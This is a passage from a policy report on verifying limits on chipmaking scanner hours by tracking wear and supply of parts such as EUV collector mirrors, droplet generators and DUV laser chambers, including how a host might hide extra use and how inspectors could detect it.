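ASML does not seem to publish how many mirrors it makes, but we can compare the host's extra use with the world's total use. If all 314 working EUV scanners fired 800 Gp a year, the extra 3,600 Gp would be 1.4% of the total. If they averaged 340 Gp, it would be 3.4%. If everyone's mirrors last equally long, the host's extra mirrors would be the same percentage of the mirrors used worldwide, whatever their lifetime. An order that small would not stand out in ASML's total output. A host doubling its hours on 100 scanners would need ten times as many extra mirrors, and ASML would almost certainly notice.

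The order would stand out more against the host's past orders. Before the agreement, the ten scanners might each have fired 800 Gp a year and together used 20 mirrors a year, at 400 Gp per mirror. Nine extra mirrors would raise one year's order by 45%. Spread over three years, they would raise each year's order by 15%, which growth at the fab could easily explain.

A patient host could build a stockpile without changing its orders. It could keep buying 20 mirrors a year, leave each one in place for 800 Gp instead of 400, and store the ten it saved. To detect this, inspectors would have to check the worn mirrors returned to ASML. There would be only ten that year instead of 20, and each would have lost about 40% of its reflectivity instead of 20%.

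For the baseline count, the inspectorate should therefore compare deliveries with returns over several years:

mirrors unaccounted for = mirrors delivered − mirrors returned − mirrors found at the baseline

Suppose ASML delivered 100 mirrors over five years and nine are missing. The host might say that they broke or that its engineers scrapped them, and after several years there may be no way to check. Those nine would be enough for a year at an overrun of 2. The inspectorate could count missing mirrors as part of the host's opening stock and allow it fewer new ones until the host presented them or showed convincingly that they no longer existed.

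The comparison should also begin before the host had a reason to stockpile parts. According to the American Enterprise Institute, Chinese firms had two years to stock up between the American export controls of 2022 and the tighter Dutch ones of September 2024. Negotiations over a limit on scanner hours could easily give a host as much time.

### Do stored parts keep?

The shelf lives of collectors and droplet generators do not seem to be public. Silicon in the collector mirror's coating oxidises easily, but Panici and Ruzic describe a ruthenium layer on top that protects it, so a mirror sealed in dry gas would probably keep for years. A droplet generator that had never held tin would probably keep for years too, because it would contain no tin oxide to clog the nozzle.

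New designs threaten a stockpile of parts more than age does. ASML's planned 1,000-watt source needs a different droplet generator, so a stock of today's generators would be useless in it. But a host could decline the upgrade and keep its older scanners running on old parts. An inspectorate might not want to encourage the upgrade, because it would also let the host produce more chips per declared hour.

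### What Chinese purchases show

The best-documented case of stockpiling in the industry involves whole DUV machines in China. Shen (2023) reported in the South China Morning Post that Chinese imports of Dutch lithography machines had reached $2.58 billion by July 2023, above the $2.36 billion that ASML had projected. In the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, the economist Sander Tordoir attributed the surge in imports to a rush to buy before restrictions took effect. He noted that each machine costs tens of millions of euros, so the purchases could affect national export statistics.

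China's share of ASML's immersion DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, according to a SpaceWar news report on a US congressional investigation. The American Enterprise Institute applied the 70% share to the 129 immersion machines ASML shipped worldwide in 2024 and estimated that about 90 went to China.

The most detailed count comes from a research group, the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS). Shilov (2026) reported it in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, and WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) gives the breakdown. Chinese chipmakers had received about 343 immersion machines since 2012, including 270 of one model, the NXT:1980i. CTS estimates that they bought about 90 of that model in 2024 and 89 in 2025 for more than €11.6 billion, or roughly €65 million each.

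WinFuture notes that nobody can check these purchases against ASML's published figures. They are at least plausible. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports that ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, so 89 would be 68% of them, close to China's share the year before.

It is less clear how many of the machines are running. WinFuture describes that number as unknown for the more capable models. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, puts the number of immersion scanners operating in China at about 350. An inspectorate could not work with that uncertainty, because a host could use parts from crated machines to keep the machines in its fabs running.

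Calling all 343 machines "stockpiled" is also misleading, since many of them have been printing chips for years. TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* summarises a narrower claim from the Financial Times that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. Those machines would be a stockpile in the ordinary sense.

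These reports show that chipmakers will spend billions ahead of an expected restriction, though none of them counts spare parts. An inspectorate should therefore assume that a host would also spend the much smaller sum needed to stockpile mirrors. Customs totals would not reveal that purchase. If a mirror cost €1 million (an invented figure), 36 of them would cost about half as much as one immersion scanner.

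ASML's own sales records would be far more useful. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, breaks down toolmakers' sales to China by type of customer, with some figures running to April 2025. An outside body can evidently get such data, and an inspectorate would need similar data for individual parts.

### Cleaning a mirror in place

A host could also get more use out of the mirrors it has declared. The hydrogen in the source already removes some tin from them, and researchers have tried to speed this up.

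Panici and Ruzic describe an experiment in which van Herpen and colleagues used a hot tungsten filament to split hydrogen into single atoms and removed a 10-nanometre film of tin. The cleaning rate started at 28 nanometres a minute but fell to 0.3 as the film thinned, probably because some tin settled back on the surface. A plasma works better because its ions strike the tin and help the hydrogen react with it. In one comparison, removing each tin atom took about 90,000 hydrogen atoms without the ions and 2,500 with them.

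The most realistic test took place at ASML's site in San Diego. Researchers from the University of Illinois covered a collector mirror in tin, laid small tin-coated silicon samples on it, and placed a plasma antenna in its central hole. Nine centimetres from the antenna, the plasma removed 1 to 1.5 nanometres of tin a minute, but at 100 watts it did not cover the whole mirror.

A uniform layer of tin that reduced the mirror's reflectivity by a fifth would be only about a nanometre thick, so the plasma could remove it within minutes even at a slow rate. A splash 20 micrometres thick would take two weeks to remove at 1 nanometre a minute. Large particles cause most of the lost reflectivity, so a host would probably recover only part of it this way.

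Partial recovery could still hide a lot of use. Suppose each cleaning restores half of what the mirror has lost. A mirror that has lost 20% goes back to a 10% loss, and at the 2021 wear rate it would take another 200 Gp to reach 20% again. The host could cover its extra 3,600 Gp with 18 cleanings a year, or about two per scanner, without extra mirrors.

Cleaning the mirror would also defeat an inspectorate that measured reflectivity only at the start and end of the year. A dishonest host's mirror would lose 36%, but the host could clean away half of that before the inspectors returned, leaving the same 18% loss that an honest host's mirror would show after 360 Gp.

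Monthly readings would help, because they would show the mirror losing 3 percentage points a month where the declaration implied 1.5, and then suddenly recovering. A host that cleaned its mirrors a little every night would be much harder to catch, because its readings would look like those of an honest host whose mirrors wore slowly. Inspectors would then have to look for the cleaning equipment. The Illinois antenna needs its own power supply and sits inside the source vessel, so an ASML engineer who opened the vessel would probably notice it.

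Cleaning might also leave marks. Panici and Ruzic report that a hydrogen plasma restored the reflectivity of tin-coated mirror samples, but in a separate test it blistered a mirror capped with silicon nitride. A mirror capped with zirconium nitride was undamaged, so inspectors would need to know which cap a mirror had before treating a lack of blisters as evidence that it had not been cleaned.

### Refurbished mirrors

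Refurbishment removes far more of the evidence. *LPP collector mirrors* describes two methods. In the first, engineers keep the original stack of layers, repair the damaged top and add a new cap. This restored average reflectivity to 39.8%, about 90% of the original 44.7%. In the second, they strip off the whole stack and apply another. One mirror reflected 39.8% when new and 43.8% after recoating.

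These results mean that a host could restore a worn mirror it had kept as scrap, so an inspectorate should keep counting the mirror until the host returns it or inspectors see it destroyed. A mirror repaired by the first method starts with a 10% loss, so at the 2021 wear rate it would last only 200 Gp before reaching 20% loss. The host would need 18 mirrors repaired this way for its extra year, or nine fully recoated ones.

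Methods for refurbishing collector mirrors date back to at least 2013. *Lifetime and refurbishment of multilayer LPP collector mirrors* (2013) describes cost-effective methods from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOF, when collectors lasted a little over 80 Gp. Platonov, Kriese and colleagues (2013), from the optics maker Rigaku, presented two more ways to strip old coatings, using wet chemicals or an ion beam.

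Applying the new coating is harder. Feigl and colleagues aimed to keep the layer spacing correct to within 15 picometres, much less than the width of an atom, across a steeply curved mirror. Their company, optiX fab, uses sputtering machines that weigh 12 tons each, according to Bühler. The company reports investing €15 million in its optics plant (Feigl, Perske and colleagues, 2023, *10 years of EUV multilayer design, fabrication, and characterization*). A government could easily afford that, but an inspectorate could list and monitor the machines able to coat a mirror of this size, much as the IAEA monitored the machines that made Iran's centrifuge parts.

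Mirrors sent abroad for recoating would have to cross the fab's perimeter and a border. Refurbishing them inside the country would avoid the border. ASML plans a facility in Beijing to maintain and refurbish equipment, according to Techzine's *ASML expands in China, but Huawei emerges as EUV challenger*. If a domestic workshop handled EUV mirrors, inspectors would need access to it, or at least to its records of which serial numbers came in and went out.

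The same techniques could help inspectors. PTB, Germany's national measurement institute, mapped the reflectivity of whole collectors at 3,360 points, so an independent laboratory can make maps that distinguish uniform wear from tin drips. A host's own coating would probably also differ from ASML's in its cap or layer spacing, and a laboratory could check for these differences against a sample.

### Running on dimmer light

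Swapping mirrors later is still the cheapest option because it needs no equipment. If the host kept each mirror until it reached a 50% loss, twice the declared use would take 7.2 mirrors a year, fewer than the nine an honest host would use by replacing them at a 20% loss. Measuring the returned mirrors would expose the delay.

With twice the pulses, the host would expose only about 1.7 times as many wafers, because each wafer needs the same amount of light and a worn mirror reflects less of it per pulse. A mirror used until it has lost 50% of its reflectivity averages 75% of its original reflectivity over its life, compared with 90% for one replaced at a 20% loss.

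### Parts from idle and retired machines

A part taken from another scanner does not pass through customs or a storeroom. If a host moved a mirror from one machine to another, ASML's delivery records would not change and the count of spares would still be correct.

Taking parts from declared scanners leaves fewer of them to run, which limits how much extra use a fab can hide this way. Each scanner can fire for about 4,400 hours a year, so the fab in the example needs nine or ten working machines to reach 40,000 hours and cannot strip many of them for parts. If it had declared only 1,000 hours for each of its ten machines, five could run for double the declared total while the other five supplied parts.

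Machines outside the declared fleet matter more. ASML's internal list had 26 retired EUV systems. If each still held a mirror with 200 Gp of life left, together they could supply 5,200 Gp, almost a year and a half of the extra use in the example. But they belong to several owners, and some are probably early models whose parts would not fit current scanners.

The inspectorate therefore has to count whole machines, including those that no fab is using. SemiWiki, an industry website, reports that HSMC, a Chinese start-up, pledged an ASML scanner as collateral for an $80 million bank loan and then collapsed without producing a wafer. The scanner was presumably a DUV machine, but a count based on working fabs would have missed it.

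Some parts may already have moved between machines in China. TNW reports that a new Chinese DUV scanner uses lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that such lenses were available on China's secondary market. The scanner's lenses could have come out of an ASML machine, though no one has publicly traced their origin.

For a retired scanner, inspectors could record the serial numbers of the main parts and seal the covers, or have ASML take away the mirror and droplet generator. For an idle scanner that the host wants to keep in working order, inspectors could instead arrive without notice and ask for a short test exposure. If the machine made no light, the host would have to show them where the missing parts were.

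### How long could a hidden stock last?

A host with a few unrecorded mirrors could defeat even careful measurement of the declared ones. Its engineers would replace the declared mirror with a hidden one before each undeclared run and swap them back afterwards. The declared mirrors would then show only the wear expected from the declared use. At eight hours per swap, this would be practical on a capped machine, particularly if the host saved its undeclared work for a few long runs.

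The stock would run out eventually. At an overrun of 2, nine mirrors with a life of 400 Gp would last one year. Ten years would take 90 mirrors, nearly as many as the fab bought in the five years before the agreement. Inspectors should easily notice a gap that large when they compare deliveries with returns. At an overrun of 1.2, however, the same nine mirrors would last five years.

A seal on the collector door would guard against a small stock of hidden mirrors better than an improved baseline count would, because the host would have to open that door twice for every undeclared run. Older scanners have no separate collector door and would need several seals. A seal would not stop the host from cleaning the mirror already inside, so the inspectorate would still need surprise reflectivity readings.

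## Could parts and repairs come from outside the manufacturer?

A host that wanted to keep cheating would need new parts once its hidden stock ran out. Orders from ASML would appear in the accounts, so the host might look for gray-market parts, which come from outside ASML's authorised channel, and for engineers who do not work for ASML.

The parts could come from four sources:

- resold genuine parts, taken from scanners that other owners have sold or scrapped, or from a supplier's surplus;
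- new parts that ASML delivers to an authorised customer elsewhere, which then passes them on;
- worn parts that someone other than ASML refurbishes;
- copies made in the host's own country.

How plausible each source is depends on the part.

### Who makes the parts that wear out

ASML names Carl Zeiss SMT as its only supplier of collector mirrors and describes the arrangement as exclusive. Zeiss's capacity limits how many scanners ASML can build. An inspectorate could therefore compare the number of collectors Zeiss ships with the number ASML ships.

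Other organisations know how to make these mirrors, though. Fraunhofer IOF's *EUV/XUV Coatings* shows a 660-millimetre collector made by the German research institute. The institute's spin-off optiX fab (2023) lists collector optics among its products and supplies EUV optics directly to chipmakers and to companies that build scanners and light sources. A fab that buys EUV mirrors from optiX fab would therefore not look unusual, although this does not mean that the company sells collectors to fabs.

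Refurbishment is the most plausible outside source of collectors, particularly for a country with its own coating industry. A host that had its own worn mirrors recoated could reuse the large, precisely curved body underneath, so nobody would have to make a new one.

The droplet generator is harder to replace. ASML seems to make it in San Diego, where over 400 employees also build EUV "Inline Refill Modules" and DUV light sources, according to ASML's *No two days are alike in this fast-paced precision cleanroom environment*. The refill modules presumably keep the generator supplied with tin. A used generator is a poor purchase because its nozzle may already contain particles. A new one from a cooperative customer would be much better.

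The drive laser, a carbon dioxide laser that fires at the tin droplets, comes from the German company TRUMPF. Photonics Online's *ASML Honors TRUMPF For New EUV Laser* (2025) describes the partnership as exclusive. TRUMPF's next model has more than 450,000 parts and weighs over 20 tons, according to Defense and Munitions' *ASML honors TRUMPF for new EUV laser*, so smuggling a whole one is unlikely. But a host would usually need only a few optics or electronic modules. Carbon dioxide lasers are common in metal cutting, and many engineers outside ASML know how to repair them.

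ASML does 95% of the laser repairs itself. TRUMPF does the rest, and keeps spare parts in Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. An inspectorate could compare TRUMPF's records with ASML's. However, no wear rates for the laser seem to be public, so even complete records would not yet be enough to estimate how many hours a machine has run.

| Part | Maker | Most plausible outside source | Main obstacle |
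|---|---|---|---|
| Collector mirror | Carl Zeiss SMT | Refurbishing the host's own worn mirrors | Coating a large curved surface evenly |
| Droplet generator | ASML | A cooperative customer elsewhere | Short life, so the host needs many |
| Drive laser modules | TRUMPF and its suppliers | Independent repair or resale | Matching ASML's settings |
| Tin catcher and vessel liners | Not public | Local copies | Keeping the vessel clean |
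| Pellicles | Several companies | Local production | Surviving in a powerful source |

No public case of gray-market trade in these EUV parts seems to exist, so these judgements are based on who makes each part and how hard it is to make.

### Parts from another customer

A cooperative customer could pass many mirrors to the host without ASML noticing. Suppose a chipmaker abroad has 100 scanners that each fire 800 Gp a year, and it replaces each scanner's mirror every 400 Gp, so it uses 200 mirrors a year. The host in the earlier example needs nine extra mirrors to double its 20,000 declared hours. If the chipmaker gave it nine and ran its own scanners on the other 191, each mirror would have to last 419 Gp instead of 400. At the 2021 wear rate, the mirrors would return to ASML having lost 21% of their reflectivity instead of 20%, a difference too small to look suspicious.

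ASML might notice that nine mirrors never came back. To prevent this, the host could return its worn mirrors to the chipmaker, which would send them on to ASML with its own. ASML would then have delivered 200 mirrors and received 200 worn ones. The remaining evidence would be in the chipmaker's fab, where the machines would have had 191 mirror swaps.

The main defence is that ASML's EUV customers have little reason to supply parts to a foreign rival. They all depend on ASML, and a customer that an inspectorate caught doing this could lose far more than it earned from nine mirrors.

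A chipmaker that owns fabs in several countries is a more worrying case. If an agreement capped its fab in one country but not its fab in another, the company could move parts between them without an accomplice. Inspectors would have to track parts across the whole company, and they would need access to service records from countries that had not agreed to limit their own scanners.

### The second-hand market

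There is an active market in older lithography machines. About 95% of the systems ASML sold in the last 30 years are still in use, and many customers sell machines they no longer need. ASML takes part in this trade. Its *Refurbished systems* describes how engineers in Linkou, Taiwan, take an old machine apart, repair and test each module, and reassemble the machine, which then comes with a new warranty. They can also upgrade the machine or convert it to another model.

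That programme covers ASML's "classic" machines, which are older than its EUV scanners. Few EUV scanners have been retired and there is no visible large second-hand market for them, so a host would find it much easier to buy an old DUV wafer stage than an EUV droplet generator. This will change as the first EUV models age, so the agreement should cover the dismantling of scanners before many of them reach the market.

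Suppliers could bypass ASML by selling parts that it rejected or never ordered. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, and parts from other companies account for about 80% of the cost of its materials. ASML would have no record of the parts they sold elsewhere, so the inspectorate would need production figures from the makers of the most important parts.

### The Chinese prototype

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) is the most detailed account of gray-market lithography parts. It describes a prototype EUV machine that a team of former ASML engineers finished in early 2025 in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip at the time of the report.

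According to Reuters, the builders salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought parts from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through chains of companies that hid the final buyer. About 100 recent graduates take apart components of EUV and DUV machines and put them back together. A camera films each desk, and staff get a bonus when they successfully reassemble a component.

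Almost all of this comes from people Reuters did not name. Two people with knowledge of the project described the prototype, the salvaged parts and the intermediaries. One of them and another unnamed source said the prototype uses export-restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. Chinese authorities and Huawei, which reportedly coordinates the work, did not respond.

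Reuters found documents supporting some of the surrounding facts, but none of them shows which parts went into the prototype. Government papers describe signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) for experts working abroad. Patent filings show that a team under Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. Listings on Alibaba's auction site show that sellers in China were auctioning older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025.

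If the account is right, a government can obtain controlled lithography parts through intermediaries. But the account does not show that anyone can obtain a steady supply of the same part, which a host with worn-out droplet generators would need. A laboratory can also adapt its design to the parts it can buy, while a host needs parts that fit a particular ASML model.

The government wanted the machine to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In July 2026, Reuters still described the machine as years from production.

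A second Chinese project shows how far local EUV sources have to go. In October 2026, the start-up Langdao Silex demonstrated a prototype source with just over 15 watts of power, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. That is about 6% of the 250 watts that ASML had reached by 2019. Langdao Silex said that 90% of the components were domestic and that it needed three to five years to commercialise the source.

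Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that South Korean experts doubt China can build a viable EUV lithography machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspected that the announcement was partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their export restrictions were pointless.

The low power does not show which component is weak, because the output depends on the laser, the droplets and the mirror together. A source that is useless for making chips could still contain a good droplet generator. An inspectorate would learn more from testing individual Chinese components than from the power of the whole source.

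Local suppliers may also learn from filling ASML's orders. The Chinese crystal maker Castech has disclosed that both ASML and Huawei are customers, according to TNW. It spun out a precision optics company in 2022, and a Huawei-backed fund bought 37% of that company the next year for about $15 million. The company is meant to help replace Zeiss's lenses in DUV machines. Making EUV collectors would require quite different skills, but the company would already have some experience in precision optics.

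### Repairs without ASML

Outside engineers have reportedly upgraded some DUV machines as well as repaired them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* summarises a Financial Times report that Chinese fabs had fitted wafer stages, optics, sensors and control systems from secondary markets. Some parts came from dismantled machines outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated the parts.

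The technology news site Fudzilla, summarising the same report, attributes the details to multiple unnamed sources, who said fabs had bought the parts abroad and shipped them into China. Under the export rules, ASML may not improve a machine's speed or layer-alignment accuracy by more than 1%. ASML said it complied with the law and did not support upgrades beyond what it allowed.

Another report suggests that outside work on these machines can damage them. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Damaged DUV Machine in Reverse-Engineering, Called ASML for Help* (2025) describes how Chinese engineers allegedly took apart an older DUV machine to learn how to copy it, damaged it and had to ask ASML for help. The story came from The National Interest, an American magazine, which cited unnamed sources. Wccftech, a hardware news site, noted that ASML had not verified it.

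Asia Times gives technical reasons why such an accident is plausible. A DUV scanner moves two wafer stages beneath its lens and controls their position to less than a nanometre. Removing a stage can disturb the alignment, let in particles and remove the reference points the machine uses to measure position. Engineers may then need software keys from the manufacturer to restore the machine.

The two reports could both be true. Replacing a complete module with a similar one is much easier than taking a machine apart to see how it works, and specialists who used to work on these machines would make fewer mistakes than newcomers.

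Swapping an EUV collector is probably one of the easier jobs. On newer machines, the collector mirror has its own door. Engineers would still have to align the mirror and keep the vessel clean, but they wouldn't have to touch the wafer stages or projection optics. A fab whose engineers had watched ASML do the swap several times might manage it without ASML's help.

In its 2025 report, ASML warns investors of the commercial risk that customers may do more of the service work themselves or find other suppliers. An inspectorate could not easily replace ASML's work orders with records from a small repair company that answers to the host.

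### How much know-how would a host need?

Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that a country gains less from having an EUV machine than people fear. They wrote a month after the June 2026 dispute between US officials and ASML.

Gilli and colleagues conclude that access to a machine alone does not let a country reproduce and operate the technology at competitive performance and scale. They reason that the machine depends on thousands of interdependent processes, with tolerances often smaller than an atom, so a small error in temperature, vibration or timing can reduce the number of good chips or stop production. Engineers who have a machine can study its components and some of its design choices, but this does not give them experience in making all the parts work together, relationships with suppliers,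 or the ability to maintain the machine.

This is a good argument against the idea that someone could quickly build a rival to ASML from a smuggled scanner. The 15-watt source and the unfinished Shenzhen prototype fit it well. It applies less well to a host that already runs ASML's scanners, for two reasons.

The host already has much of the knowledge that Gilli and colleagues say a machine cannot transfer. ASML installed the host's scanners, trained its staff and still repairs the machines. A copied part also goes into a working system, so engineers can compare it with the original and test it in place.

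The host's secret production doesn't have to be competitive, either. Suppose a copied mirror reflects 30% of EUV light instead of 41%, and lasts 100 Gp instead of 400 (the copy's figures are invented). At a 60% duty cycle, the scanner's output per hour would fall by 18%. The extra 3,600 Gp would require 36 copies instead of nine genuine mirrors. A commercial chipmaker would reject such a mirror, but a host with thousands of idle hours might accept it.

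Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says it is very difficult to produce DUV machines that can run all day, every day, for a year (Liu, 2026, *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*). A host that wants an overrun of 2 on a 2,000-hour declaration also does not need a machine that reliable.

Low quality does matter for droplet generators. ASML's lasted only about 100 hours in 2014. If a local copy were no better, the host would need 330 of them to cover 33,000 extra hours of droplets, or 33 for each scanner. The host could probably find the time to fit them, but an unstable generator can spray tin over the collector and use up the mirrors the host was trying to save.

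Gilli and colleagues' argument therefore applies best to parts that interact closely with the rest of the source, such as the droplet generator. It applies little to a recoated mirror, and hardly at all to a genuine part from another fab, because ASML's know-how is already built into that part.

### Two precedents from aviation

Aircraft are a useful comparison because they also wear out with use and depend on a foreign manufacturer. Iran received 79 F-14 fighters from the United States before its 1979 revolution, after which American support ended. Iran still reportedly flew 25 of them over Tehran in a single display in 1985, though many outsiders had expected the fleet to stop flying. Estimates from 2013 and 2014 put the number still in working order at between 19 and 28, roughly a quarter to a third of the original fleet.

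Iran got parts for its F-14s without the manufacturer by stripping some aircraft, making parts locally and buying others through smugglers. The United States was also a source. The Pentagon sold surplus F-14 parts until January 2007, when it stopped because of concern that they could reach Iran. It also had retired aircraft shredded. An agreement on scanners could similarly require that the main parts of retired EUV systems be destroyed.

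The precedent shows that a government can keep complex machines running for decades without their maker, but with fewer of them working. If a host could run only a third of its ten scanners, those scanners could fire for about 15,000 hours a year in total, less than the 20,000 hours it was allowed. Scanners in regular use are also harder to maintain than fighter jets, which spend most of their time on the ground.

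In another way, the scanner host has an easier task than Iran did. It can still buy enough parts from ASML to cover its declared hours and has to find only the extra ones elsewhere, whereas Iran had to replace the whole supply.

Russian airlines offer a more recent case. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and the European Union banned the sale of aircraft and parts to Russia, whose airlines relied mainly on Boeing and Airbus jets. Passenger numbers fell from 111 million in 2021 to 95 million in 2022, but recovered to almost 112 million in 2024. Airlines took parts from grounded aircraft and imported others through third countries. In 2023, Reuters analysed customs records and found that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts had reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023.

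A host would struggle to build a similar network for EUV parts. Airlines fly tens of thousands of jets, and independent dealers and repair shops trade parts for them. ASML lists only 314 working EUV scanners, so a dealer with a stock of collectors would attract attention.

The Russian trade was also visible in customs data, even though sanctions had not stopped it. An inspectorate would count that as a success, because it needs to detect parts more than to block them. But $1.2 billion of parts is much easier to see than a few collector mirrors. If a collector cost €1 million (an invented price), nine would be worth less than 1% of the Russian imports.

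### Traces for an inspector

Each source of outside parts would leave a different mark on the accounts.

| Source | What the serial number would show | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Resold genuine part | ASML sold it to someone else | Auction listings, sale contracts, customs entries |
| Another customer's part | ASML delivered it to another fab | Too few swaps in that fab's service records |
| Refurbished part | Inspectors have seen it before | Less wear than at the last reading, or a different coating |
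| Local copy | No number, an invented one or a duplicate | Different materials, and a workshop able to make it |

Serial numbers work best if ASML and its main suppliers give the inspectorate a complete list of them. Inspectors could then check the number on any mirror or droplet generator they found and learn within minutes where the part was supposed to be. If the same number turned up in two fabs, at least one of the parts would have a false number.

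A number on a label is easy to copy and paperwork can be forged, so the part itself needs some form of authentication. In aviation, engine makers discovered in 2023 that a London dealer, AOG Technics, had sold thousands of parts with forged certificates. Some scanner modules could carry a chip that answers a coded challenge from the machine, which would then record the part's identity. Wccftech reports that ASML's DUV machines can already detect which replacement parts are installed, but it does not explain how.

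A host could defeat a simple chip by moving it from a worn part to a new one, so the chip should break if anyone removes it, and the inspectorate should keep the keys. Even then, the host controls the scanner and might change its software to accept any part, so inspectors would need to query the chip with their own reader.

Mirrors are harder to fit with electronics because they sit beside a hot plasma, so inspectors would have to rely on machining marks and coatings. A familiar body with an unfamiliar coating would be good evidence that someone had refurbished the mirror.

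Customs data would help less. Trade statistics group parts for all kinds of chipmaking equipment under one heading, 8486.90, so they would not distinguish a collector from a pump or a wafer handler. Inspectors would need the individual shipping documents, where they could look for crates of the right size and weight, particularly from companies that had recently bought a retired scanner. The host's customs service might hide an import, but it could not alter the exporting country's record of the shipment.

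Resale records can help inspectors before a part reaches the host. The agreement could require owners to report every sale of an EUV scanner, and dealers to report the main parts they removed. Inspectors could also watch public auctions, as Reuters did on Alibaba. Even if a chain of intermediaries hid the final buyer, they would struggle to hide that a machine was sold and that its mirror is missing.

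Finally, inspectors could count worn parts, since a part from outside still leaves a used one behind. The parts balance then becomes

parts from outside = worn parts found + closing stock + unused returns − opening stock − receipts

In the earlier accounts, the fab consumed nine mirrors, so there should be nine worn ones. If inspectors find eleven, two came from somewhere else, even if every delivery note is in order.

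A careful host would hide the extra two from inspectors, perhaps by recoating them or by breaking them up and mixing the pieces with other scrap. Inspectors should therefore check the fab's waste and repair workshops as well as its storerooms. On surprise visits, they should also read the serial numbers of the mirrors inside the scanners, because a scanner needs its mirrors in place to make chips, even if the host has thrown away the worn ones.

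## Does the method work for DUV machines, and what would a service ban do to it?

A DUV scanner has no tin and no collector mirror, so an inspectorate would have to look at other parts, mainly those in the laser. A large fleet probably needs enough replacements of these parts to reveal a big overrun, if somebody records them. ASML often keeps those records for the DUV machines in China, but the US Congress is considering a bill that would stop ASML from servicing the machines.

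### Why DUV hours matter

ASML has never shipped an EUV scanner to China, so a limit on scanner hours there would in practice be a limit on DUV hours. According to Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab without EUV has to expose each of the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. They estimate that Chinese fabs need 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

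Each DUV hour is therefore worth less than an EUV hour, but China has several hundred immersion scanners. Fedasiuk and Torres put the speed of most machines that Chinese firms bought in 2024 at 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At 275 wafers an hour, an extra 2,000 hours of production on one scanner would add 550,000 exposures. If each wafer has 12 critical layers and each layer needs three exposures, that is enough for the critical layers of about 15,000 wafers.

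Fedasiuk and Torres also estimate that the 90 or so machines bought in 2024 could sustain several million 7-nanometre wafers. That seems possible only if other scanners print many of the easier layers. If the 90 machines never stopped, they would make about 217 million exposures a year, enough for about two million wafers at roughly 100 exposures per wafer.

### Which DUV parts wear with use?

The excimer laser in an immersion scanner sends rapid electrical discharges through a mixture of argon, fluorine and neon in a metal chamber. Each discharge erodes the electrodes slightly, and the fluorine also corrodes them, so the chamber wears out as the pulses add up. These lasers usually have two chambers, one that makes a pulse of a precise wavelength and one that amplifies it.

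| Part | What its wear follows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Laser chambers | Pulses | Engineers can rebuild them |
| Laser windows and other optics | Pulses and the energy of each pulse | Wear changes with laser power |
| Laser gas | Pulses and time | Easy to buy, and some fabs recycle neon |
| Immersion hood and water filters | Hours with the water flowing | Water can flow when the machine is idle |
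| Wafer tables | Wafers | Customers can use other suppliers |
| Projection lens | Total light over many years | Fabs rarely replace it |

The laser chambers look the most useful. Laser makers usually quote a chamber's life in tens of billions of pulses. An immersion laser typically fires about 6,000 pulses a second, far fewer than an EUV source. At that rate, a billion pulses take about 46 hours of firing.

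Suppose a host declares 2,000 hours of production a year on each of ten scanners, and the laser fires for half of that time. Each laser then fires 21.6 Gp a year. The table below shows how many chambers the ten scanners would use at three illustrative lifetimes, and how long an inspectorate would need to detect an overrun. The detection times are based on the same error rates as for collector mirrors (5% false alarms and 95% detection) and on part lives that vary as much as in the Poisson model.

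| Chamber life | Chambers a year, ten scanners | Time to detect an overrun of 2 | Time to detect an overrun of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Gp | 22 | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 40 Gp | 11 | 18 months | 5 years |
| 60 Gp | 7 | 27 months | 7.5 years |

Replacements on a single scanner are too rare to measure its use. With 100 scanners, the times in the table fall by a factor of ten, so inspectors could detect an overrun of 1.5 within a year even from the longest-lasting chambers. China's fleet is large enough for this, and about 270 of its roughly 343 immersion scanners are the same model. If those 270 have similar lasers, inspectors could establish one average chamber life for most of the fleet.

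Chamber counts would still have the problem that limits the mirror count, because any error in the average chamber life affects the estimate for every machine. A host could also keep an old chamber going by raising the voltage, or have its own engineers rebuild it. Measuring electrode wear would probably give better evidence than counting chambers, just as measuring reflectivity gives better evidence than counting mirrors.

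At least two companies make these lasers: Cymer, a California subsidiary of ASML, and Gigaphoton of Japan. An inspectorate would need records from both. Cymer has sold service contracts priced by the pulse, so it has already billed customers using its lasers' pulse counters, even though the counters sit in the customer's fab.

The other parts are mostly useful as cross-checks. Immersion parts have the same weakness as tin droplets, and ASML does not see every wafer table replacement. The glass in the lens slowly becomes denser under 193-nanometre light, but nobody would want to take a working lens apart to measure it. Worn DUV reticles may be the best check on the laser, because the lines on many of them widen as the fab exposes more wafers.

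### Do the machines need service every six months?

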